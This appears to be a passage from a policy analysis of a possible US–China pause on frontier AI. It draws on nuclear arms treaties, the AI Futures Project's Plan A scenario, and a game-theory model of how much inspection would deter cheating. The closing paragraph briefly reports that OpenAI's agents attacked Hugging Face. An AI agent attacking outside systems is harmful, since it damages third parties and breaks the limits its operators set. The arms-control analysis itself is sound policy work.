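Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests because instruments of the time could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Testing continued underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

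The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but countries kept developing new weapons through underground tests. An AI agreement that covered only what outsiders could see would limit the largest training runs at known data centres. Developers would have a reason to shift to smaller runs at scattered sites.

By December 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to let inspectors in, and the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors then spent years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

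Inspectors could watch chip factories as they watched missile factories under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But that treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one after the deadline would have proved a violation. AI chips would stay legal, and finding one would not show how it was being used. The treaty also provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

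### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has described what a much more intrusive agreement could look like in a scenario called Plan A. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause:

- each country declares its compute;
- inspectors count chips and audit data centres;
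- developers train models only in audited clusters of chips;
- both countries make their research transparent.

The rule on audited clusters would define violations clearly, much as the 1987 treaty did. Any training run outside those clusters would break the agreement, so inspectors would still have to find the run but would not have to work out what it was for.

Plan A's schedule allows six years between the agreement and the pause, which would give the two countries time to develop and test inspections. But they would have to reach the agreement before AI gets to the level at which development is supposed to stop. If the takeoff began before 2029 and lasted only 9 to 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, Plan A could start too late.

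### When would both countries keep their word?

Gan uses a game to work out when two governments would sign and comply with an agreement. Each country either pauses or advances. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

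If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that advances alone, without an answer from its rival, gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. The full set of payoffs, with the leader's first, is:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both advance. Monitoring helps if it catches a secret advance within the response window, the time a country has to detect and answer the advance before losing its advantage. The country that has kept its word then restarts its programme, and both get a payoff of 1.0. Its threat to restart is believable because waiting would leave it with a payoff of only 0.6.

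A country that cheats therefore gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating stops being attractive once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

Suppose monitoring uncovers cheating at an average rate of m findings a month. Over a window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is

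1 − e^(−mw).

This reaches 32 percent when mw is about 0.383, so monitoring must produce at least 0.383/w findings a month to deter cheating. For a 12-month window, that is 0.032 a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring, which lowers each one's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Each country's payoff is 2.5 from cooperation and 1.0 from a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. This maximum equals the minimum needed for deterrence when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, deterrence requires monitoring that lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

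The longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower that starts to cheat would need to catch the paused leader. The gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of the monitoring needed | Worth paying (limit 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
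| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9 at most, when catch-up time falls below the critical window. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and cooperation could last until month 31.8. The planned 36-month pause would then be so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

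Delays in responding also matter. Cooperation would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme, and at the same point if compute instead doubled every three months. An agreement that limited new chips could therefore last longer, and inspectors would probably find it easier to check deliveries than to judge how existing chips were being used. Companies would object because they want more chips to serve customers.

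### How far can the example be trusted?

Nearly all of these inputs are assumptions. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control, and the catastrophe risks and the cost of monitoring are also illustrative. The leader's window is set at 12 months, and the follower's initial catch-up time is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement.

Estimates of Chinese compute fit a catch-up time of seven to nine months better than one of 12. Gan finds that cooperation could last eight months if the catch-up time began at 9.1 months, but only two and a half months if it began at 7.6. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, the catch-up time would begin at 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement to start unless monitoring became cheaper. Stronger Chinese chipmaking would therefore make both an agreement and a one-sided slowdown harder.

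The example is also too pessimistic because the game treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat. Yet in the simulation behind the game, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Few governments would stake their security on a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat. That chance makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent over 12 months would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries would pay for in the example.

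Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than 18.9 months, although the two are only roughly comparable because Plan A pauses at a higher level of capability. Gan suggests adding a commitment to equal safety research, which inspectors would verify along with the pause. This would make the pause safer and therefore worth more to both countries, extending cooperation to month 25.5 in the example. A five-year pause would probably also need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in chips.

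Even a well-monitored agreement can fail for lack of trust. Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium because a country that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by waiting.

### Would China stop while it was behind?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship allows. In remarks reported by VOA, he said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. China would have to give up that chance if it agreed to a pause.

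Gan's example leaves out this problem because each country expects the same share of control from a pause as from a race. Suppose instead that China expected 50 percent of the control if it raced, but only 30 percent if a pause froze the American lead. With the other numbers unchanged, its gain from cooperating would fall from 1.5 to 0.78, and the critical window would rise from 6.89 months to about 36 months. The follower's window is at most 12 months, so China would refuse to sign.

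Washington could offer compensation, such as more chips for Chinese companies to use in audited data centres. Inspectors could then check that the companies were using the chips to serve customers and not to train stronger models. Trump seems unlikely to make that offer soon, since he said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only older chips.

The best reply to McGuire is that racing might endanger the country that does it. In the game, a country is tempted to cheat partly because advancing alone carries only a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If both governments believed that risk was above 34 percent, cheating would be worth less than complying, even if nobody found out. They would no longer need monitoring to deter each other, but each would still need to be confident that the other also believed the risk was that high.

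The agreement becomes harder to enforce if only one country fears a catastrophe. Gan also runs the game with the much higher risks from the takeoff simulation, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of causing one. In that version, for the first six months of the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating. A follower that took the danger less seriously could exploit this.

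Neither government acts as if it believes the risk is that high. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA. Xi talks about human control, but his government is still funding China's effort to catch up.

Their dialogue could therefore matter more than its results so far suggest, if it changes what either side believes about the danger. McGuire himself thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that this conversation was the "low-hanging fruit". American officials could begin by explaining to Chinese officials how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, leaving out anything that would help someone repeat it. The United States would give up little of its lead, and Chinese officials could judge whether their own companies' agents might carry out a similar attack.
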